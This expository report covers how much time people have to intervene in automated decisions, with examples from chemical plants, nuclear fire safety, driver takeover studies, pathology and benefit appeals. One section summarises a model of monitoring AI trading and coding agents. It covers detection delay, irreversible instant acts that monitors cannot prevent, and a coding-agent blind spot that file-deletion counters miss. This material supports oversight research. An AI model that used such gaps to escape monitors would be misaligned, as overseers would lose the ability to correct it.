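# Time limits on human control of automated decisions in power grids, war, medicine, public benefits and finance

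## When human intervention can still change the outcome

People are supposed to correct wrong decisions that automated systems make or carry out in power grids, war, medicine, public benefits and finance, but they have only a limited time to do so. When a fault spreads through a power grid, as in the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, generators can disconnect one after another before an operator has worked out what is happening. A patient whom triage software has ranked too low may still recover if a clinician notices, and how long the clinician has depends on the patient's condition. A claimant whose benefit an agency has stopped by mistake may have weeks to appeal, but the rent falls due in the meantime. Once a mistaken trade has settled, the law may treat the transfer as final, and the losing side can then only ask for its money back.

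The *intervention window* is the period between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which a person can still change the outcome. A sign is usable only if it reaches someone who can recognise it and act on it, so an alarm that nobody on shift can interpret does not open the window. When the window closes depends on which outcome is at stake. An appeal can restore a stopped benefit payment months later but cannot recover the flat the claimant lost in the meantime, so the same decision can have a long window for the money and a much shorter one for the home. A window is long enough only if it leaves a person the time they need to intervene.

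### Wiener's argument

The worry that people may be too slow to correct their machines is older than most of these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common argument that, because nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put into it, people can interfere with its operation or change its policy whenever they like.

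Wiener's reply applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. He allowed that people can perhaps understand every part of any machine they build, sooner or later. But machines do a limited range of tasks far faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. Human criticism, Wiener wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. He compared this to driving a car that may hit the wall before the driver can see the danger and stop.

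To intervene effectively, people need information about what is happening as well as time to react. Wiener described human action as feedback action, meaning that people use such information to guide what they do. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the muscles and tendons give no information about the body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch can't use it effectively without knowing when to.

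Another of his examples unfolds over months. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Stopping the line at any point in those six months would have helped, but no usable sign reached the owner, so the window for intervention opened too late to matter. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and find timing failures throughout it, from indicators that lag behind events to actions that come at the wrong moment.

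Wiener concluded that when an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Both conditions matter, because people can correct a fast action afterwards if it is reversible, and may have time to correct a slow, irreversible one before it is complete.

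Wiener's own discussion of "push-button war" shows why the advice is hard to follow. A learning machine that decided when to push the button could not train on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. It would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener reasoned from examples and offered no measurements, so the article shows that correction can come too late, but not how often.

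### Approval, veto, advance limits and later review

A person can take part in an automated decision in four main ways. Before the system runs, people can set *advance limits* on what it may do. Under *approval*, the system acts only after a person agrees. Under a *veto*, it acts unless a person stops it in time. In *later review*, a person examines the decision after the system has acted, for example in response to an appeal or a request to cancel a trade.

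Approval and veto both let a person stop an act beforehand, but they differ in what happens when the person is slow. A slow approval delays the act, and the delay may itself do harm if a patient is bleeding or the grid is failing. With a veto, the system acts unless the person objects in time, so a slow response allows the act the veto was meant to prevent.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew this distinction in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles that ranked the division of work between person and computer on ten levels. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reprint the list in *Human control of AI systems*. At Level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At Level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The four arrangements fit onto the scale and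 a timeline roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Nearest level in the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | Before the system runs | The system acts within the limits | None |
| Approval | After the system selects an action and before it acts | No action follows | 5 |
| Veto | After the system selects an action and before a deadline | The action goes ahead | 6 |
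| Later review | After the act | The act stands | 7 and 8 |

Level 6 gives a person a restricted time to veto. The computer selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". Sheridan and Verplank do not specify how much time is "plenty", and they assume there will be enough, which is the hardest condition to secure. A system that announces each action but acts before anybody could read the announcement is designed for Level 6 but works like Level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then informs the person what it did. The higher levels also make later review precarious, because people cannot easily appeal against an action they have never heard of. At Level 8 the computer reports only if someone asks, and at Level 9 it decides what to report.

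Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale has become less relevant, even to the researchers who created it. They also report complaints that it lacks empirical validation, omits moral responsibility, and does not allow the division of work to change during an operation. The scale also leaves out limits set in advance, because it describes only who does what when a decision comes up.

Tsamados and colleagues use a framework that divides human control into phases before, during and after a system's deployment. This works well for a weapon, whose deployment is short. A benefits system, however, may run for years, so an appeal against one of its decisions comes after the decision but while the system is still deployed. The time limit that matters to the person affected is the one on the individual decision.

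### Control and oversight

It is odd to say that someone controls a decision by appealing it afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish *control* from *oversight* after reviewing how writers on management and on AI use the words. Control is operational. It takes place before or during the system's operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the act or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. By these definitions, advance limits, approval and a workable veto are kinds of control, while an appeal is a remedial kind of oversight.

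Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the border between oversight and control is not sharp. They recognise *active oversight*, in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in when something goes wrong, but they note that this prevents harm only by triggering some form of control. They also give the example of a human quality inspector at the end of an automated production line. The inspector is overseeing the system if "the system" means the machinery, but is part of its control if "the system" means the whole line. It is up to management to decide and document which description applies.

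Active oversight requires a supervisor who understands what the system is doing and can step in before the harm appears. Fuel injection in a car engine happens too fast for anyone to step in, so engineers rely on limits defined in advance. This works because they know the system and can specify the situations it will meet. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, there may be plenty of time to read the changes, but often the developers themselves cannot tell what a change will do. Wiener's driver and factory owner had the same two problems of speed and understanding.

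*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it, including halting, modifying or overriding a single output in real time before harm occurs. It therefore counts as oversight much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The difference matters because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. That duty will seem much lighter to a reader who takes oversight to mean later review than to one who takes it to include a working stop button.

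For questions of time, the narrower definitions are more useful because they make an organisation say whether its people act before or after the failure. They don't settle whether an intervention is too late, though, because people can sometimes still change the outcome after the act. An appeal that restores a benefit before the rent is due counts as oversight for Manheim and Homewood, and it falls well inside the intervention window. They also give the example of banks, which sometimes catch a fraudulent payment late but can still reverse it at an acceptable cost.

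### Tracking and tracing

A separate line of research concerns what makes human control *meaningful*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later based a philosophical theory on it, with two necessary conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate these conditions for engineers and designers.

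The first condition is *tracking*. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, someone who always accepts a new job only because it pays more is tracking money, and not necessarily the rewards of the work itself. The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and possible effects. A person who supervises an automated car without understanding the traffic rules does not meet this condition.

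Neither condition states how much time a person must have to intervene. A protective relay disconnects part of a power grid when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the threshold reflects the reasons that people care about, and the engineer who chose it fully understands the relay, both conditions hold even though no operator has time to intervene.

The theory seems to account for time by implication. If a system acts before a clinician's objection can reach it, it fails to respond to a relevant human reason, and so fails at tracking. But the theory identifies this failure only after someone has established that the clinician was too late, and it doesn't help a designer decide how long the system should wait.

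Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add four design properties to the theory, one of which addresses time more directly. It requires that people have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes having resources such as time. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second limits the driver's ability to steer to safety, however well the driver understands the car. An employer who receives a hiring tool's assessments only after the selection has finished has no control over the selection. An organisation should therefore not hold people responsible for failing to act when they had no time to do so, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not say how much time would be enough.

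A 2019 definition by Boardman and Butcher, reported by Liu and Xu, requires that people make informed choices "within adequate timeframes" but doesn't specify what counts as adequate. A period that is generous in a control room would be far too short for a benefits appeal, so a general theory probably can't be more specific, and the time limit has to be set for each domain.

### Who is able to intervene

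Who can intervene also varies by domain. In a power grid it is the control-room operator, in war the commander who can authorise or call off an attack, and in triage the clinician. When an agency stops a benefit, the claimant usually has to object before anyone reviews the decision. In finance, traders who made a mistake may depend on an exchange to cancel the trade or on a bank to hold the payment.

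Gaube and colleagues hold that intervention requires both the ability to recognise that action is necessary and the causal influence to carry it out. A clinician at the bedside may have both, but elsewhere they often belong to different people. A claimant may know at once that the agency has the wrong income on file but be unable to restart the payment, while the official who can restart it has no reason to open the file. Some of the time available for intervention is then spent getting the information from the claimant to the official.

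People in different roles at the same hospital can help different patients. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report for a particular patient. A system designer looks for a decline in the model's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it, and a compliance officer can use reports from patients to insist on retraining. Of the three, only the radiologist can help a patient whose current report is wrong.

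Gaube and colleagues also require oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must designate people for the role and train them. Operators, commanders and clinicians fit that description reasonably well, but benefit claimants do not. Nobody has appointed or trained them, and they may not even know that software had a part in the decision. Yet the correction often cannot begin until the claimant objects.

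## Time available and time needed

The *time needed* to intervene has five parts. The person has to notice the sign (detection), work out what is wrong (understanding), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action), and then the response has to work (effect). For example, an operator who orders a valve to close one minute before a tank overflows is too late if the valve takes two minutes to shut.

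The *time available* is the length of the intervention window. Subtracting the time needed from it gives the *time margin*:

time margin = time available − (detection + understanding + decision + action + effect)

In an invented example, a pump has failed to switch off, and the tank it feeds will overflow 20 minutes after the high-level alarm sounds. The crew spends two minutes noticing the alarm, four finding the cause, one deciding what to do and two walking to the valve, which takes another minute to close. They need 10 minutes in all, which leaves a margin of 10 minutes. Because the steps follow one another, a delay in any of them, such as a wrong first diagnosis or a long walk, reduces the same margin. If the margin is negative, the intervention comes too late, however well the crew performs each step.

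### Physical and chosen deadlines

The tank has a *physical deadline*, one that nature or engineering sets. It overflows when it is full, whatever the company's rules are. A *chosen deadline* comes from an organisation, a rule or competition, and somebody could extend it. Examples are the last day to appeal against a benefit decision and the countdown on a veto.

People have some influence over physical deadlines. The company could have bought a bigger tank or a slower pump. But once the tank is filling, nobody can postpone the overflow by agreeing to a later deadline, whereas an official can sometimes accept an appeal that arrives a day late.

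One situation can involve both kinds of deadline. Suppose the plant's control software displays a notice that it will open a second inlet valve unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. The software's designer set that limit, and nothing about the tank requires it. If the operator cannot judge the notice in time, the designer caused the problem and can fix it by lengthening the countdown. A negative margin against a physical deadline is harder to fix, and the options include an earlier warning, a faster crew or an automatic cut-off. Deadlines set by competition fall somewhere in between. A trading firm that waits for human approval may lose business to rivals that don't wait, so it cannot cheaply extend the deadline alone, although a rule binding all the firms could.

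### Process safety time

Chemical plants have a standard way to work out the time available. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the definition of *process safety time* in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. It is the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. They estimate it with a simple division:

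process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

The values might be temperatures, pressures or liquid levels. Akintoye and Harrow then check the estimate against a simulation of the plant, because the rate of change may vary as the fault develops.

The standard's definition counts time from the failure, while the formula counts it from the alarm. The trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides process safety time into the time until the measurement reaches the trigger point and the time left for a response after that. If the invented tank overflows 30 minutes after the pump fault and the alarm sounds 10 minutes in, the process safety time under the standard's definition is 30 minutes, but the crew has only 20 minutes to respond. Setting the alarm at a lower level would give them more time but would also cause more alarms during ordinary operation.

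Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a column that separates xylene from other chemicals. In one scenario, the plant loses its refrigerant supply, and the gas leaving a compressor heats up from its normal 62°C, past an alarm at 80°C, to the equipment's limit of 120°C. In the other two, pressure builds up in the column or the liquid at its base drains away. EEMUA, an association of equipment users, recommends allowing operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. Operators would have far less time than that in all three scenarios, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an operator's response to the alarm could not count as a layer of protection, although the alarms remained in the design.

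A long process safety time does not help operators if the alarm fails. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, operators got no high-level alarm as a tank filled because a level sensor was faulty. An independent switch that should have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

### Why an average response inside the window is not enough

The crew in the invented example took 10 minutes, but another crew, or the same crew on a bad night, would take longer. Suppose that the time needed follows a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 10 minutes and a log-standard deviation of 0.5. The times can never be negative, and they have a long tail of slow responses. About two thirds of responses take between 6 and 16.5 minutes. The mean is a little over 11 minutes, well inside the 20-minute window.

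Even so, the crew is too late about 8% of the time. The share of late responses changes quickly with the length of the window:

| Time from alarm to overflow | Share of responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 1.4% |

If the alarm sounds 10 minutes late, the tank still overflows at the same moment, so the crew's window shrinks from 20 minutes to 10. The crew is no slower, but its failure rate in the table rises to half. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* accounts for this by including the delay before the cue when calculating the margin. It uses the median time for the crew's response. An analyst cannot tell from a margin based on a median how often a crew will be late without also knowing how widely the response times vary.

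The time available may vary too. If the time to overflow is also lognormal, with a median of 20 minutes and a log-standard deviation of 0.3, and is independent of how fast the crew works, the crew is late about 12% of the time instead of 8%.

Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what else protects the plant. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts alarms that rely on an operator into two classes. An alarm in the lower class reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most. To claim a larger reduction, a company has to show that the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together fail less than 10% of the time when needed. In the invented plant, lateness alone accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, which leaves less than 2 for a broken sensor, a wrong diagnosis and a stuck valve combined.

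### Demonstrating a margin in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much evidence of a sufficient time margin to demand. American rules normally require a plant to protect its shutdown equipment from fire with physical measures, such as a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants asked for exemptions because their operators could go out and work valves or circuit breakers by hand. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a guide for judging such requests, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852). The guide distinguishes a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. A crew that finishes in time on one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. A reliable action is one that different crews can repeatedly complete in time under somewhat different conditions.

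The guide uses a timeline to compare the time available with the time needed. It starts at T0, the first indication of a fire, which may already have been growing unnoticed. By T1 the crew has confirmed the fire and located it. By T2 they have fetched their tools, reached the equipment, operated it and checked that it responded. T3 is the last moment when the action can still keep the plant safe, and the time margin is the interval between T2 and T3. The analyst is supposed to calculate T3 pessimistically. For example, if the fire might disable a valve at any point, the analyst should assume it does so at the moment that leaves the operators the least time.

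The plant has to measure T1 and T2 by having a crew carry out the actions. It should pick the crew at random, not only from those trained most recently. Tools should be in their usual places, and operators who would need breathing apparatus in a real fire should wear it. The margin has to cover conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as smoke, water on the floor, a jammed door or fear. A plant that cannot show that there is enough time can change the procedure, for instance by sending more people, or go back to physical fire protection.

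In 2004 the NRC looked for data on how large the margin should be. It found none that it could apply directly, so it convened a panel of experts. Their estimates suggested a factor of 2, so an action that takes 15 minutes in a demonstration should have 30 minutes available. The NRC later dropped the rule it had wanted the figure for, but kept the exercise in the guide as an illustration and warned analysts not to treat the factor as a general requirement.

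The invented tank shows why the warning is sensible. The crew's median time is 10 minutes and the window is 20, exactly twice as long, but the crew is still late 8% of the time. The panel wanted a low probability of failure and gave 1% as an example. A window of twice the median time achieves 1% only if the log-standard deviation is about 0.3 or less. A single demonstration cannot establish that, because it yields one time from one crew.

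Analysts still use the guide. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used its definition of manual actions and interviewed plant operators about how long such actions take. Interviews are cheaper than demonstrations, but an operator who has never performed an action in smoke may underestimate how long it takes.

### Why some designs credit no action in the first minutes

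Safety engineers *credit* an action when their analysis relies on it to prevent an accident. For some designs, they credit no operator action during the first minutes after an alarm. Designers expect operators to respond during that time, but want the plant to stay safe even if nobody has done anything useful yet.

If the tank overflowed five minutes after the alarm, the invented crew would finish in time in only about 8% of cases. An automatic cut-off or enough spare capacity in the tank therefore has to prevent an overflow until most crews would have had time to understand the problem. Operators can then take over.

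A 1994 American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets such time intervals for safety-related actions in nuclear plants. According to the NRC, the standard states that operators should in practice be able to act sooner than its criteria provide for. The intervals are therefore design allowances, not forecasts of how people will perform. The NRC decided not to base its fire margins on them because the underlying data were limited and the intervals were probably too cautious for most of the actions in question.

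A fixed interval is crude, but the alternative is to trust an estimate of how fast people will respond. The International Society of Automation (ISA) points out that designers can estimate human performance but cannot calculate it. A designer who wants to avoid paying for an automatic cut-off has a reason to overestimate how fast people will respond. The estimates seem to go wrong in practice. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a 2016 paper on the website of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attributes a disproportionate share of process accidents to actions that went wrong or came too late.

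### When monitoring is fast enough

Alarms in a plant usually sound when a measurement crosses a set limit. Detecting that software has started to misbehave can take longer, because the evidence builds up over many noisy readings. Nagaraj and Lee (August 2026) model this delay for AI agents, programs that take actions such as placing trades, in the fourth chapter of their monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names.

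In their model an agent has a safe range, for example a limit on how much it may borrow to trade. A fault or an attack sets it drifting towards the limit. Monitors take readings at intervals and raise the alarm when the evidence is strong enough, and a control then stops the drift. For this to work, the following has to hold:

expected detection delay + reaction time < escape time

The *escape time* is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift, which is the same division that Akintoye and Harrow use for process safety time. Nagaraj and Lee derive the detection delay from how often the monitors look:

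expected detection delay = interval between readings × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ D)

Here α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D measures how much each reading reveals about the fault. The ½ accounts for a fault starting, on average, halfway between two readings. The rest is the number of readings the monitors need to gather enough evidence of a fault, and tolerating fewer false alarms raises that number and lengthens the wait.

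Nagaraj and Lee's example is a trading agent with a reading every 0.1 seconds, α of 0.001 and D of 0.2. The monitors need about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, and the control takes another 0.05 seconds to react. The agent takes 20 seconds to drift out of its safe range, so a total delay of 3.55 seconds is short enough. With a reading every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a delay of over 17 minutes, long after the agent has left that range. The delay exceeds 20 seconds once readings are more than about 0.57 seconds apart. Nagaraj and Lee state that all these parameters are illustrative and leave estimating real ones to future work. Their simulations confirm that the formulas follow from the model, but don't show how fast any actual trading system drifts.

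Only a machine can react in 0.05 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee note that requiring human review lengthens the reaction time. In their example, a person would have about 16 seconds to react after the alarm. Someone who needed 30 seconds would be too late even if detection were instantaneous.

The condition also compares an *expected* delay with the escape time, so relying on it can lead to the same mistake as relying on the tank crew's average. In the model, the agent moves randomly as well as drifting. If detection and reaction take exactly as long as the escape time, there is at least an even chance that the agent has already crossed the limit. Nagaraj and Lee therefore ask for the condition to hold with some margin.

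Faster monitoring does not help detect a change that has no effect on what the monitors measure. Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts the files it deletes, but none records which files. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting essential ones at the same rate, and nothing else the monitors measure changes as a result, the detection delay is infinite.

### An irreversible act of zero duration

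The chapter's main result concerns acts that nobody can undo, such as a payment that has gone out. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no monitoring, however fast, can lower the probability of such an act. The argument has four premises:

1. The act has no duration. It happens in an instant, with no interval between its start and its completion.
2. Monitors and controllers can respond only to what they have already observed, so they learn of the act only when it is complete.
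3. The rate at which such acts occur depends only on which actions the agent is able to take. Nothing that monitors or controllers do while the agent is running changes it.
4. The acts occur at random, at a constant average rate λ.

The probability of at least one such act in a period T is therefore 1 − e^(−λT). It does not depend on the number of monitors, their speed or their powers. If the acts came once a week on average, the chance of one on any given day would be about 13%, however many monitors there were. Only lowering λ would help, which means limiting the agent's possible actions before it starts. Trading desks do this when they place a hard cap on order size at the gateway to the exchange.

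The conclusion follows, but the third premise comes close to assuming it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and present the result as a corollary of that assumption. In their simulation, the probability stays flat whatever the monitors do, but this cannot support the premise because they drew the times of the acts independently of the monitoring.

They defend the premise by arguing that halting the agent helps only if it is done before the act, and that the controller learns of the act only as it happens. That is right for an act that comes without warning. But if the agent behaves strangely for several minutes before it sends a disastrous payment, a monitor could notice and somebody could shut the agent down, which would stop any further payments. The third premise excludes this case, so the result covers sudden acts much better than acts with warning signs.

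The first premise fails if a bank holds each large transfer for an hour before releasing it, because the transfer then takes time and someone can cancel it before it completes. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result no longer applies in this case. The longer the hold is compared with the time needed for detection and reaction, the more the transfer resembles a reversible act. They class such a hold as prevention rather than monitoring because someone has to build it in beforehand.

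The hold is still useless without monitoring. Suppose the bank's staff need as long as the tank crew, with a median of 10 minutes and the same spread. They will be too late about 0.02% of the time if an alert reaches them as the hold begins, and 21% of the time if it reaches them 45 minutes later. If no alert comes, the money leaves when the hold ends. The hour is a chosen deadline, so the bank could extend it, but every legitimate transfer would then wait longer too.

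## How long people need to understand and decide

Taking hold of a machine's controls can be much quicker than working out what to do with them. A driver can grab the steering wheel within a second and still not know that a lorry is overtaking. Researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness* and usually divide it into three levels, following the engineer Mica Endsley. *Perception* means noticing the relevant facts, such as brake lights ahead. *Comprehension* means understanding what they mean, for example that the traffic has stopped. *Projection* means anticipating what comes next, such as reaching the queue in four seconds. In the sum for time needed, perception counts as part of detection, and comprehension and projection count as understanding.

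The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British study of self-driving cars, uses the same three levels. People take in basic facts quickly, but they need longer to interpret a road sign or to work out how events will affect the road ahead. In the earlier research it reviews, drivers' response times after an alert ranged from 3 to 20 seconds.

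### Drivers taking over from automation

Cars are among the settings where researchers have most often timed how long people take to understand a situation and decide what to do. With partial automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. With conditional automation (Level 3), drivers may read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, typically a sound and a message on a display.

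*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the hazard, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so the averages may understate how long a driver needs when facing a real emergency for the first time.

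These times partly reflect how long the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and drivers who had more time generally took longer, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A designer therefore can't treat the time needed as fixed and subtract it from the time available. People respond faster when they have less time, but partly by looking around less. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but dangerously, with violent braking or steering. Their own data cover only how soon drivers acted, not how well, and leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all of the studies used simulators.

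More recent evidence supports the distinction between reacting and understanding. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different scenarios. The time until drivers first deliberately steer or brake varies much more. In one experiment listed in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The physical movement was the same, so they presumably needed the extra second to work out where the other cars were.

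Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver, because a minority need far longer. They also point out that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. The 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded averaged only 1.14 seconds. Giving everyone a very long warning isn't a complete solution, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

### After the hands return to the wheel

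Drivers may still be driving badly several seconds after they take control. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 15 drivers take over on a test rig and steer around an obstacle. The drivers barely steered during the first second, overcorrected between about two and six seconds, and steered steadily only after that. Some chose a lane before they had properly taken in the traffic. Drivers who were given less time finished looking around sooner, possibly because they looked less thoroughly. The sample is small, and the boundaries between the phases rest partly on recordings of three drivers.

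Drivers who take over from an automated car may recover their steering before they recover mentally. In simulators, their mental load has taken roughly 10 to 15 seconds to settle. Part of the reason may be *attention residue*, in which drivers keep thinking about what they were doing before. In *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers* (2026), the amount of residue drivers reported depended on their motivation, their tendency to let their mind wander while driving and how demanding the driving was.

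The Department for Transport's researchers tested 97 people in two driving simulators, with eight drives each. The participants watched films, played Tetris, read magazines or did puzzles until roadworks or clearing traffic triggered a request to take over the driving. The rules for the first approved system of this kind give drivers 10 seconds to respond. The participants did not know about that limit and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Some took more than 10 seconds. Those using a phone often began to drive while still busy with it, so their fast takeover times did not show that they understood the road. After the request, most participants looked at the road and the speedometer, but few checked their mirrors.

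In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied takeovers on real roads by drivers using Level 2 systems, who should have been watching the road throughout. Wang and Zhou measured danger by *time to collision*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When the drivers braked, it reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

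A designer who stops timing when the driver takes control would miss the most dangerous moment in many of Wang and Zhou's cases. The figures don't prove that the drivers made matters worse, because the cars were already closing in and nobody knows what the systems would have done had they stayed on.

These numbers don't apply directly to other kinds of work. Driving is a familiar skill, the hazard is usually in view, and the driver has only a few possible responses. A grid operator may face dozens of alarms from a fault hundreds of kilometres away, and an official reviewing a benefit decision may have to read a long file and phone the claimant. Neither could understand the problem in three seconds. But in these jobs too, it is probably true that a few people take far longer than the average, and that the first response, such as silencing an alarm or opening a file, comes before full understanding.

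### Time pressure and advice from AI

A person in a hurry can save time by accepting the software's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

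In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure makes this tendency worse. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

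The AI's estimates helped on the whole, even though about half of them contained substantial errors. Without the AI, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they could take their time and 15.3 under the countdown. With it, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. But the countdown also made the experts rely more on the AI. On Rosbach and colleagues' scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The increase is statistically significant and of medium size, about half the standard deviation of the individual changes.

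The team counted automation bias separately. A common form of DNA sequencing needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so the team checked whether each expert's estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The 7% understates how often wrong AI estimates misled experts, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right.

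Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. In the 38 cases, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied so widely, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The finding about reliance is stronger, although in some earlier experiments people relied less on automation when time was short. Rosbach and colleagues add that time pressure in hospitals typically comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well.

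Whether a human check improves a decision also depends on who is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people outperformed the AI and reduce it where the AI outperformed people. The AI systems tested are now several years old, and AI will probably outperform people more often as it improves. But the experiments measured average performance, and a human check that lowers the average slightly might still be worth having if it prevents a rare disaster.

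### What volume does to each decision

A heavy caseload shortens the time available for each decision, even if nobody sets a time limit. Someone who has to approve 100 decisions an hour has 36 seconds for each, with no breaks. Officers have reportedly approved military targets in about 20 seconds, and insurers' doctors have reportedly denied claims even faster.

Suppose an approver has one hour for 100 decisions and a proper check takes three minutes. The approver can check 20 and has to approve the other 80 unread. If two of the 100 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the approver will check 0.4 of the wrong decisions on average. This means that four out of five errors get through on average, even if the approver recognises every error they check.

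If the approver checks every decision properly, a queue forms. The backlog grows by 80 decisions an hour and reaches 640 after an eight-hour day, which would take one approver another 32 hours to clear. Each check takes three minutes, but a decision may wait days for it, and by then it may be too late to change the outcome. Four more approvers would prevent the queue, so the 36-second deadline follows from a choice about staffing.

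Without the extra staff, organisations tend to end up with *nominal approval*, a recorded human approval given without the time or information needed to judge the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. A person cannot realistically approve every action an AI agent takes as it plans and carries out a long task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that an agent whose approver is purely formal is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy states.

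### Loss of skill

People who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice at doing it themselves. The more reliable the machine is, the less often they have to take over, so they are out of practice for the hard cases that remain. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software.

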